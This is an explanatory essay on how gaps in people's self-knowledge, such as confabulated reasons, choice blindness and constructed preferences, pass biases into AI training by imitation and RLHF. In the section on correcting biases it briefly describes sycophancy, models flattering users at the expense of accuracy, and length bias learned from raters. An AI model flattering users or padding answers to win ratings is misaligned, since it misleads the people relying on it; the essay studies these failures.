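# How gaps in human self-knowledge limit learning from human behaviour and preference data

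## How machines learn from people, and where self-knowledge enters

Many AI systems learn how to behave from text that people wrote, records of what people did, and people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. These data reflect people's skills and values, but also their mistakes. People can often point out their own mistakes when asked, but this depends on self-knowledge, meaning what they can correctly say about their own reasons, preferences and values. When people lack this knowledge, a system can learn their mistakes without anyone being able to report them.

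Suppose a developer pays a rater, a person who judges model outputs, to compare two answers about the side effects of a medicine. The rater picks the longer one and sincerely says that it was more accurate, but both answers contain the same facts, and the length swayed her. Most other raters lean the same way, so a model trained to produce the kind of answer that raters pick learns to write longer answers. The rater's comment makes the problem slightly worse, because it seems to confirm that her choices track accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), lists length bias among the difficulties that developers meet when they train on preferences.

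### Three ways of learning from people

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what people did or wrote in the same situation. The data are pairs of situations and human actions, such as a camera image and the driver's steering angle, or a stretch of text and the word that came next. The developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives the human action a higher probability. The result is a policy, a rule that takes a situation and returns an action. The procedure does not represent what the person was trying to achieve.

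Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, is imitation learning of this kind. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with John McCain, a deadline under a gambling law and a clause about plant breeders' rights, much as a badly formatted web page might. Developers then train the model further on written demonstrations of good answers to a set of requests. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, is still imitation learning, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

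Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what the person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and searches for behaviour that scores well. In the inverse method, the developer supplies a record of a person's actions, a description of the options they had, and an assumption about how people choose among options. The algorithm then fits a reward function under which the recorded actions would have been likely. For example, a commuter might drive the coast road every day although the motorway is ten minutes faster. An algorithm that imitated her would learn to take the coast road, whereas an inverse method might conclude that she dislikes heavy traffic. It could then use that conclusion to plan a route for her in a city she has never visited, but if the conclusion were wrong, the error would affect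 that route too.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a similar inference from judgments instead of actions. Lambert divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow requests. Second, raters compare the model's outputs, and the developer uses the resulting preference data to fit a reward model, a network that predicts which output raters would prefer. Preference data records which of two or more outputs a rater chose, or what score the rater gave. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model to raise its scores. The second step keeps very little of the rater's judgment. In early work at Anthropic, the company that develops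 the Claude models, raters marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to a binary signal before fitting the reward model.

To get from choices to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Boltzmann model of choice, in which people choose the better option more often the larger its advantage:

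P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the rater picks the better one. If r(A) exceeds r(B) by 1 and β = 1, the rater chooses A 73% of the time. Raising β to 3 brings the rate to 95%, and at β = 0 the rater chooses each option half the time. To train a reward model, the developer fixes β, commonly at 1, and searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time, the best fit at β = 1 gives the longer answer a reward one point higher, which pushes the language model towards longer answers in the third step.

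### Where self-knowledge enters

The formula has no term for the rater's reasons, and the algorithm receives only what people chose, not what they believe about their choices. Self-knowledge still matters, because training involves more than an algorithm and a table of choices. It enters the process at four points.

Self-knowledge enters most directly through explanations and self-reports. Interfaces for collecting preference data often let raters add notes, and some experimental methods train on written comments or corrections instead of bare choices. Developers also read the comments to interpret the choices. In the example of the two medical answers, a developer who asked the raters to explain their choices would have wrongly concluded that the data measured accuracy.

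Gaps in self-knowledge also enter through written guidelines, because people can write down only the standards they are able to state. Before raters start work, the developer and the company that supplies the raters agree on instructions that set out priorities and difficult cases. Increasingly, an AI judge follows such instructions in place of the raters. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a language model reads a request, two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. These picks serve as preference data. Anthropic says the later training of Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, aimed to bring its behaviour in line with the values in a written constitution.

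Experiments can test how much is lost when people's preferences are written down as criteria. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two ways of judging AI agents' plans for repairing damage after a harmful event. One gives a language model a written list of criteria, and the other trains a reward model on the choices of people who used the same list. People may weight the criteria differently from one scenario to the next, and the list does not contain those weights. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a gap between people's choices and what stated criteria predict. Changing the AI judge that scored the criteria moved the results by a few hundredths at most, so a weak judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap may reflect knowledge that people have but cannot express, or people may simply have left some criteria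 out.

Self-knowledge also helps raters correct their biases. A rater who knows that length impresses her can discount it or warn the developer. If she does not know, someone else has to notice the bias. Anyone can check for a preference for length by counting words, but other biases are harder to see from outside. Lambert observes that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, reflects human weaknesses that often fall outside the criteria a developer would think of giving to raters.

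The last place self-knowledge enters is the designer's own model of how people choose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed β treats every departure from a rater's underlying reward as uniform noise. For any β above zero, the model predicts that raters will choose the better option more than half the time. If most raters pick the worse of two answers, the fitted reward model therefore ranks that answer higher, whatever positive β is used. A designer who knew that length biased the raters could add a term for it, so that the model attributed some of the choices to length and the rest to quality. Without that knowledge, the designer will mistake the bias for something raters value. To identify such biases, designers rely partly on psychological research and partly on their own sense of how people decide, which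 is a form of self-knowledge with the same limits as anyone else's.

### Three gaps, and how they differ from random error

"People do not know themselves" covers several different failures, and they damage training data in different ways.

A rater who prefers the longer of two answers may be mistaken about why she chose it, even if her preference is real and steady. Experiments on introspection examine how often this happens. Such mistakes do not by themselves spoil the data, since people can choose well for reasons they cannot give, as fluent speakers do when they reject an ungrammatical sentence. But they do mean that researchers cannot use the rater's explanation to check whether her choice rested on something relevant.

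In other cases a rater has no settled preference to report. Asked which of two polite greetings is more helpful, she may have no view, but the interface still requires her to choose. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. A constructed preference is one that the person forms when asked, so it depends on how the question is asked. Only the constructed preference carries some information about what the person considers important. This distinction also matters for attempts to repair biased data. Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that an AI judge rates as likely to reflect a bias, so that those comparisons count for less. Their method assumes that people hold true preferences which the bias obscures, so it cannot recover a preference where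 nobody holds one.

A person may also not know what they would endorse on reflection, meaning after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Suppose someone prefers the more flattering of two assessments of her business plan, knows that she prefers it because it is pleasant to read, and will have the same taste next year. She has neither of the other gaps, but she might still reject the flattering assessment once she found out that it had hidden a fatal flaw in the plan. Conversely, the rater who misdescribed her reasons could decide on reflection that she does want the longer answer, because it is easier to follow.

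Raters make random errors when they misread a sentence, get tired or press the wrong button, and these errors can favour either answer. Suppose attentive raters would choose A over B 73% of the time, but raters click at random in one comparison out of five. The observed rate drops to about 68%, and the fitted reward difference, at β = 1, shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. The estimate is too small, but A still ranks above B, and with enough comparisons that ranking is reliable. A shared bias, an error that most people make in the same direction, can create a difference where none exists. If two answers are equally good but raters choose the longer one 73% of the time, the true difference is 0 but the fitted difference is 1. Adding more raters with the same bias makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

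The same gap in self-knowledge can produce either random or systematic error. A rater who has no opinion and clicks at random adds only noise, while one who always picks the first answer on the screen biases the data toward whichever answer appears first. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that disagreement among raters is mainly random error when the raters understand the question in the same way, already have stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly where one answer is clearly better than the other.

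### How much human data remains

Developers have to some extent stopped relying on people's judgments, which makes these problems matter less. Lambert, writing in September 2026, puts the price of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, against less than a cent for an AI judge. Developers also make heavy use of rewards that can be checked automatically. A program tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code runs correctly, and the model trains on the result. Such a program doesn't favour an answer for being long. In these domains, the objection that human feedback matters less than it did is largely correct.

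AI has replaced human input unevenly, though. According to Lambert, AI-written demonstrations have mostly replaced human ones in fine-tuning. For preference data, academic studies find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still create the tests and the reference answers.

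Developers' disclosures fit this description. Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models by selecting preferred responses, evaluating safety and doing adversarial testing, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning, and says that chats may enter training when users press the thumbs or feedback buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists human-written text, interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, material that experienced professionals helped create, and synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models. Neither company says what share of its preference data comes from people. Hiring suggests that demand for human feedback persists. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes platforms that hire lawyers, programmers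 and journalists to write prompts, evaluate model reasoning and grade outputs. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that $400 was the top hourly rate for a civil rights attorney.

People still make the judgments that no program can check, including some used in safety training. The harm-recovery work, for example, collected human preferences because whether an agent has made adequate amends for a harm is a matter of opinion. Personalisation fits a model to an individual user's preferences, which presupposes that the user has stable ones. Evaluation also depends on people, even when an AI judge gives the verdict. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has AI judges compare websites and measures their accuracy on preferences by how often they agree with human choices. If the people favoured the flashier website for a bad reason, a judge that did the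 same would score well.

AI judges can also pick up human errors in training. The judge in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) scores answers against written criteria, and its developers train it on preference data until its scores reproduce the human ordering. AI judges also introduce errors of their own. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour long answers, react to the order of presentation and prefer outputs from their own model family, and its own comparison finds that AI preferences do not necessarily match what real users engage with. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data are the opposite. This may well be right as a comparison, but human data still contain bias, and the same book warns of several biases that pass from raters into models. Whether "low" is the right word depends on how large the shared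 biases turn out to be when measured.

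## How well people know their own reasons and preferences

Psychologists test self-knowledge by comparing what people say about a choice with what the experimenter knows about it. The experimenter may have changed something that influenced the choice, secretly switched its result, or collected enough of a person's choices to work out what they were weighing. People have looked poor at knowing themselves in tests of the first two kinds, but fairly good in tests of the third.

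### Reasons for a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers had not planned to study position and could only guess that shoppers may hold back from the first items they see and settle on a later one.

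In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered quick questions, such as naming a detergent. The researchers expected the pair "ocean–moon" to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they said that they liked the Tide box, or that their mothers used Tide. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even these reports were a poor guide to the actual effect, since for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more students reported one than the pairs can have influenced.

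People also named influences that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them. In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found them attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students who disliked him gave his accent and mannerisms as the reason, although his coldness had made these seem irritating.

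Nisbett and Wilson propose that people make these errors because they explain a choice by asking what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they decided. People would therefore credit a stocking's knit rather than its place on a table, because only the knit is a plausible reason for liking it. If they are right, people should explain their choices accurately whenever the true cause is also the plausible one, and a stranger should be able to explain those choices just as well.

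An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. Participants read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then said how each detail had affected each judgment. For intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the other three judgments, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect them, and they were about as accurate as the participants on all four judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

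They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of the influences turned out to be no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to demand of them. Other critics reanalysed the data on the job applicant and concluded that participants did have access to their own reasoning.

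These objections weaken the broad claim that people have little or no access to how they decide, but they apply less strongly to the narrower finding about the stockings. The four pairs were identical, so no difference in knit or weave can explain the preference for the right-hand pair, and people's explanations did not reveal that preference.

### Swapped choices

The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch individuals giving a false account. Magicians have long known that people can misjudge their own choices. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a technique they call forcing, in which the performer imposes an option on a spectator who then reports having chosen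 freely.

The experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, he handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden card to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed immediately in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants detected somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were very different. The researchers named this effect choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped and give reasons for the option they did not choose.

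Participants explained the swapped choices much as they explained the real ones. Judges who did not know which explanations were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations could only refer to the wrong face, as when a participant who had chosen a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others could only refer to the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn face mentioned a smile. The second kind shows that some people remembered a real reason even though they had missed the swap. A fluent and confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person is describing how they chose, but the experiment doesn't show that people choose without reasons.

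The effect extends beyond choices between strangers' faces, which are trivial and may get little attention. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, reports that people detected no more than a third of the swaps when they chose between consumer products by taste or smell. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg then tried the method on moral opinions, which people might care about more.

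Researchers approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half the group rated statements of general principle, and the other half rated statements about current Swedish controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to combat crime and terrorism. On the first page of the form, a slip of paper covered reversed versions of some statements. When the participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the reversed versions. The experimenter then asked the participant to turn back, read out three answers and explain them. Two of the three statements now meant the opposite of what the participant had rated, but the original ratings were still beside them.

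Participants corrected, or later said they had noticed, 44% of the reversals on general principles and 50% of those on current issues. Sixty-nine percent of all participants accepted at least one reversal. Three judges who did not know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations to check whether people were really defending the new position. The judges unanimously found that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

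People were more likely to notice a reversal when they felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely than others to notice. Political activity may have helped people notice reversals on familiar topics, since politically active participants caught more of them on current issues than on abstract principles.

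Hall and colleagues consider whether many people have no real attitudes on these issues, or whether the rating scale fails to capture them. A third possibility is that people trusted the form more than their memory. Someone who sees her own mark beside a statement has good reason to think she agreed with it, and participants who noticed a reversal usually assumed they had misread the question or ticked the wrong box. This would explain why people accepted the reversed answers, but it doesn't explain why so many then found convincing arguments for them.

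A swap can also change what people prefer later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues gave 40 participants another set of paired faces, swapped three of each person's choices, and then asked them to choose from all the pairs again. Participants repeated their original choice 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap. They also gave the rejected faces higher attractiveness ratings, both straight after the swap and in a final round when they saw the faces one at a time.

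Earlier studies had found that people come to like an option more after choosing it, but the choice may have revealed a preference that the first rating measured badly. Here the experimenters decided which choices to reverse, so the difference between swapped and unswapped trials is harder to explain that way. The swapped trials in that comparison included those where participants noticed the swap. Participants repeated their original choice 44% of the time when they had missed the swap and 83% of the time when they had noticed it. The difference between missed and noticed swaps is weaker evidence, because people with firm preferences may be more likely both to notice a swap and to repeat their choice.

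*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), a paper from a separate research group, describes choice blindness as replicated in a variety of domains. It is still unclear how blind the participants are. Most experiments count a swap as detected only if the person says something, either at the time or when questioned later. Grassi and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise and mental effort. Their results suggest that some people who appeared to miss the swap had registered it in some way. If so, the usual figures overstate how often people fail to detect a swap, because they include people who detected it but didn't report it. Anyone who relies on people's comments to find errors in data will miss the error in either case.

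### Preferences that depend on the question

Experiments on gambling suggest that some preferences depend on how a researcher asks about them. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with similar average value. One bet gave a high chance of winning a small sum, and the other a low chance of winning a large one. Participants chose between the bets and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each.

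If people consult a single ranking, the bet they choose should also be the one they price higher. Many participants chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott tried to show that the effect came from poor experimental method, but they reproduced it.

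Random error cannot easily explain this pattern, because the reversals run mostly in one direction. A common explanation is that people give more weight to whichever feature matches the form of the answer. A price is a sum of money, so when people set one they start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. When they choose, the odds count for more. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded more generally that people often construct their preferences when asked for them.

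Work on non-attitudes began with political surveys. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined the answers of Americans who were asked the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. If their opinions had been drifting gradually, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart, but they differed by about the same amount. Converse argued that a small minority held a fixed opinion on this question and that the others answered as if at random.

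One objection is that a vague question produces unstable answers even from people with stable views. Achen made this argument in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and estimated that, after correcting for measurement error, most people's opinions were quite steady. The survey answers alone cannot show which explanation is right, because random answers and steady opinions measured with a bad question can look similar. The question about power and housing was also Converse's extreme case, and he did not claim that people answer every political question at random.

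Even someone with a clear preference may be wrong about how they will feel once it is satisfied. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, review experiments that compare people's predictions of how an event will make them feel with the feelings they report afterwards. People usually predict correctly whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but overestimate how strongly and for how long it will affect them. In one study, university teachers expected that failing to get a permanent post would make them unhappy for years, but former colleagues who had failed to get one were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

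Wilson and Gilbert say the error arises mainly because people concentrate on the event and forget how much else will occupy them, and because they underestimate how quickly they will come to terms with a bad outcome. Levine and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of the error comes from how it is measured. Participants predict how they will feel about the event, but are later asked how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking about the event. Wilson and Gilbert dispute this. If Levine and colleagues are right, the real error is smaller than the measured one.

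Preferences about familiar things can be steadier. In *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, Lee and Hare (2023) asked 107 people to rate how much they would like each of 100 foods as a frequent snack. Participants then chose between pairs of foods that were close in value. Even so, 77% of these hard choices matched the person's own ratings, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier work that Lee and Hare cite found that people chose more consistently when they had felt sure of the options' value. So people have some idea which of their preferences are firm, at least when they judge one item at a time.

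### Evidence that people know what they weigh

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for self-knowledge. Its five studies, with 1,144 participants, tested whether people can say how much different attributes mattered to their choices. Each person in the main studies made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined the attributes.

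The researchers estimated the weights each participant actually used by having a computer search for the set that best accounted for that person's 100 choices. If someone kept giving up space for a quieter street, for instance, the fitted weight on traffic would be large and the weight on size small. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each participant's nine fitted weights and the nine reported ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films.

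About half of the participants choosing homes had an easy task, because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. But when the researchers left these people out, the averages fell only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When they removed the attributes that people had ignored, the averages were still 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51, so the results did not depend on people knowing which attributes those were.

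Morris and colleagues think older research understated self-knowledge because it assumed everyone decided by the same rule. Under that rule, a person scores each option on every attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's importance and adds the results. Only 40% of participants in the new studies seemed to choose this way. Others used a single attribute, treated every attribute they cared about as equally important, or noted which option was better on each attribute without considering by how much.

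The choice of rule matters because researchers judge the accuracy of people's self-reports against the fitted weights. Suppose a renter gives one point to the larger home, whether it is larger by five square metres or fifty. If a researcher assumes that she responds to the exact difference, the fitted weights can be wrong. She might then describe her priorities correctly and still appear mistaken. Morris and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting several rules to each person. People were worse at naming their own rule than at reporting their weights. Between 35% and 47% identified their rule correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

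Nisbett and Wilson would ask whether an observer could have done as well. To find out, Morris and colleagues showed each person in a new group all of one earlier participant's choices and asked them to report that participant's weights and method. They paid only the observers for accuracy, but the observers still did worse. Their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, averaging about 0.63 and 0.32. In the job-applicant experiment, observers had matched the participants with only a summary of each detail, so this result clearly goes against the earlier one.

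This finding does not prove that people observe their own thinking directly. A participant might remember how she chose a home in the past, or hold a theory about herself that a stranger would not share. Morris and colleagues doubt this explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age, background and similar traits. For data collection, how a rater knows what she weighed matters less than whether she can report it correctly.

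Specialists expected a lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three people guessed as high as 0.80. Senior academics were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. Decision scientists evidently underestimate people's self-knowledge in this kind of choice.

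Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained the difference well. A questionnaire about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate, much as strong moral convictions in general did not predict who would notice a reversed statement in the park. Asking raters how well they know themselves is therefore unlikely to identify the accurate ones.

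The design also helped people in ways that ordinary life may not. The table named every attribute, the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and each choice stayed on screen for at least seven seconds. Morris and colleagues accept that an attribute may be harder to report when nobody has named it, and that people may be less accurate, or less honest, where social prejudice is involved.

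### Listed attributes and unlisted influences

The difference in what people had to report explains much of the conflict. Participants in the homes study described the influence of attributes listed in a table, whereas the shoppers would have had to describe the influence of position, which no one had presented as a feature of the stockings. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the two homes on every trial, so a habit of favouring the right-hand home would have appeared only as noise in the fitted model. A participant with that habit could have reported all nine weights correctly without discovering it, and could still give a false explanation for choosing a pair of stockings.

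Nisbett and Wilson expected some of this. They predicted that people would report accurately when the real influences are easy to notice and plausible as causes, as listed attributes usually are. They differ from Morris and colleagues about how people arrive at accurate reports, and the comparison with observers supports Morris and colleagues' account. The choice blindness experiments instead test whether people keep track of what they chose, and a person may understand a choice when she makes it but lose track of it later.

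There is some evidence that people know their preferences better on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones. Converse found the least stable answers on a remote policy question, while Lee and Hare found fairly consistent choices among snacks. There is little evidence that familiarity also helps people know their reasons. Experience with homes or films made no difference to accuracy in the studies by Morris and colleagues, so a clear list of attributes may have helped people more than familiarity did.

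Rating AI answers resembles both kinds of task. When the guidelines name a few criteria and one answer is plainly better on them, a rater is much like someone comparing homes, and she can probably say what decided her choice. Most of the time, though, she reads two passages with no table of attributes, often on a subject she would not otherwise have thought about. Length, order on the screen and a confident tone can influence her, as position influenced the shoppers. A friendly tone might also raise her score for accuracy, as the teacher's warmth improved the students' opinion of his accent.

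Even trained people can have difficulty knowing their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could state with some accuracy how they weighed evidence, but suspect that these experts were reciting rules they had learned. Similarly, a rater who has studied a set of guidelines may report their priorities as her own, whether or not she followed them.

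On balance, rating AI answers seems closer to the tasks on which people do badly, particularly when two answers are similar in quality. This is a guess by analogy, because none of the experiments on stockings, faces, moral opinions or homes involved AI answers. Choice blindness tests on raters of AI text are more direct evidence. To settle whether raters know their own reasons, researchers would have to use the method Morris and colleagues used with renters. They would collect many choices from each rater, estimate the weight of both the official criteria and unlisted features such as length, and compare those estimates with what the rater says.

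## What a system copies when it imitates people

Imitation learning uses only what people did or wrote, so a habit a writer has never noticed enters the data in the same way as a skill she spent years acquiring.

### Why a perfect imitator repeats mistakes

During pretraining, developers measure a language model's errors with a quantity called cross-entropy loss. For each fragment of text, they take the probability that the model gave to what the writer put next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the model expected the writer's words and large when it did not. Suppose that 60% of the people who write about some question give answer A and the other 40% give answer B. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

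L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when q is 0.6. A model that gave A a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.98, and training would push that probability back towards 0.6 even if A were correct. The loss also does not depend on why 40% of the writers chose B. They may have slipped, repeated a superstition or known something the others did not, and the model learns to write B equally often in each case.

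The model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so it learns a different mixture of answers for a medical journal than for a gossip forum. But within one kind of context, a perfect imitator makes mistakes as often as the people it imitates. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, similarly argue that language models tend to replicate the most common patterns of word use in their training data.

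### When an imitator can outperform its demonstrators

Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. On average, about 61 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias instead gives each person a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

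Lowering a language model's temperature can have the same effect as such a vote, even if no one planned one. Temperature is a setting, chosen by developers, that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable outputs. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned the 60–40 mixture gives the more common answer 60% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and at 0.1 about 98%. Near zero, it practically always gives the more common answer.

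Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform everyone who produced its training data. They proved that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator cannot outscore its best demonstrator if all the demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, because the model's expected score is then the average of theirs.

The researchers then trained small language models on written records of chess games from Lichess. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually move sensibly but blunder at different moments, so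 the most popular move is rarely a blunder.

The third model did not play better than the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random errors largely explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves varied less in the third model's training data, as this explanation predicts, although the researchers could measure variety only in common positions.

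Lowering the temperature can improve a model's overall score while making a shared bias worse. Suppose a bias affects one question in ten, and people are right 40% of the time on those questions and 60% of the time on the rest. A typical person gets 58% right overall. A model that always gives the majority's answer gets about 88% right overall, but only 2% on the biased questions, compared with 40% for a typical person. Someone who saw only the overall score would conclude that the model had overcome human error.

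A model can outperform the people in its data in ways other than voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the averaging of errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways. In "skill selection", a model relies on different experts for different questions, and in "skill generalization", it combines what they know. Selection could help with a shared bias if a minority avoids it and the context identifies that minority. For instance, if statisticians avoid a fallacy that most people commit, a model may avoid it too when a prompt reads like a statistics paper.

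### Falsehoods that people repeat

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are common in its training text. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human baseline.

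Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording. Imitation would explain this, because a larger model fits its training text more closely, including its misconceptions. The 58% is a poor measure of everyday accuracy because the researchers had filtered out many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly.

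OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test after pretraining, but improved greatly after RLHF. Researchers now also use the test as a routine check. Horter and colleagues, for example, used it to see whether their method of reducing bias had damaged a model's other abilities, and found no significant change. A high score now means less than it once did because the questions and answers have been public for years and may appear in training data.

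Developers could correct these falsehoods because somebody knew the right answers. A doctor can mark the claim about knuckles as false even if most people believe it. An error is harder to correct when the people checking the answers make the same error, or when they judge correctly but cannot say what they based their judgment on.

### What experts leave out

Demonstrations can also mislead a model by being incomplete. As people become skilled, they do many steps automatically and stop mentioning them when they explain the work. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck, then compared what the surgeons said with a list of steps drawn from detailed interviews with experts (*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, 2014). On average,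 the surgeons left out 51% of the actions, 73% of the decisions and 71% of the clinical knowledge.

The interviews used cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks what she notices and decides at each point. These questions raised the share of steps that the surgeons described from 44% to 66%. The surgeons knew much more than they said when they taught, although three surgeons are too few for precise estimates, and a list compiled from experts may omit steps that none of them notices.

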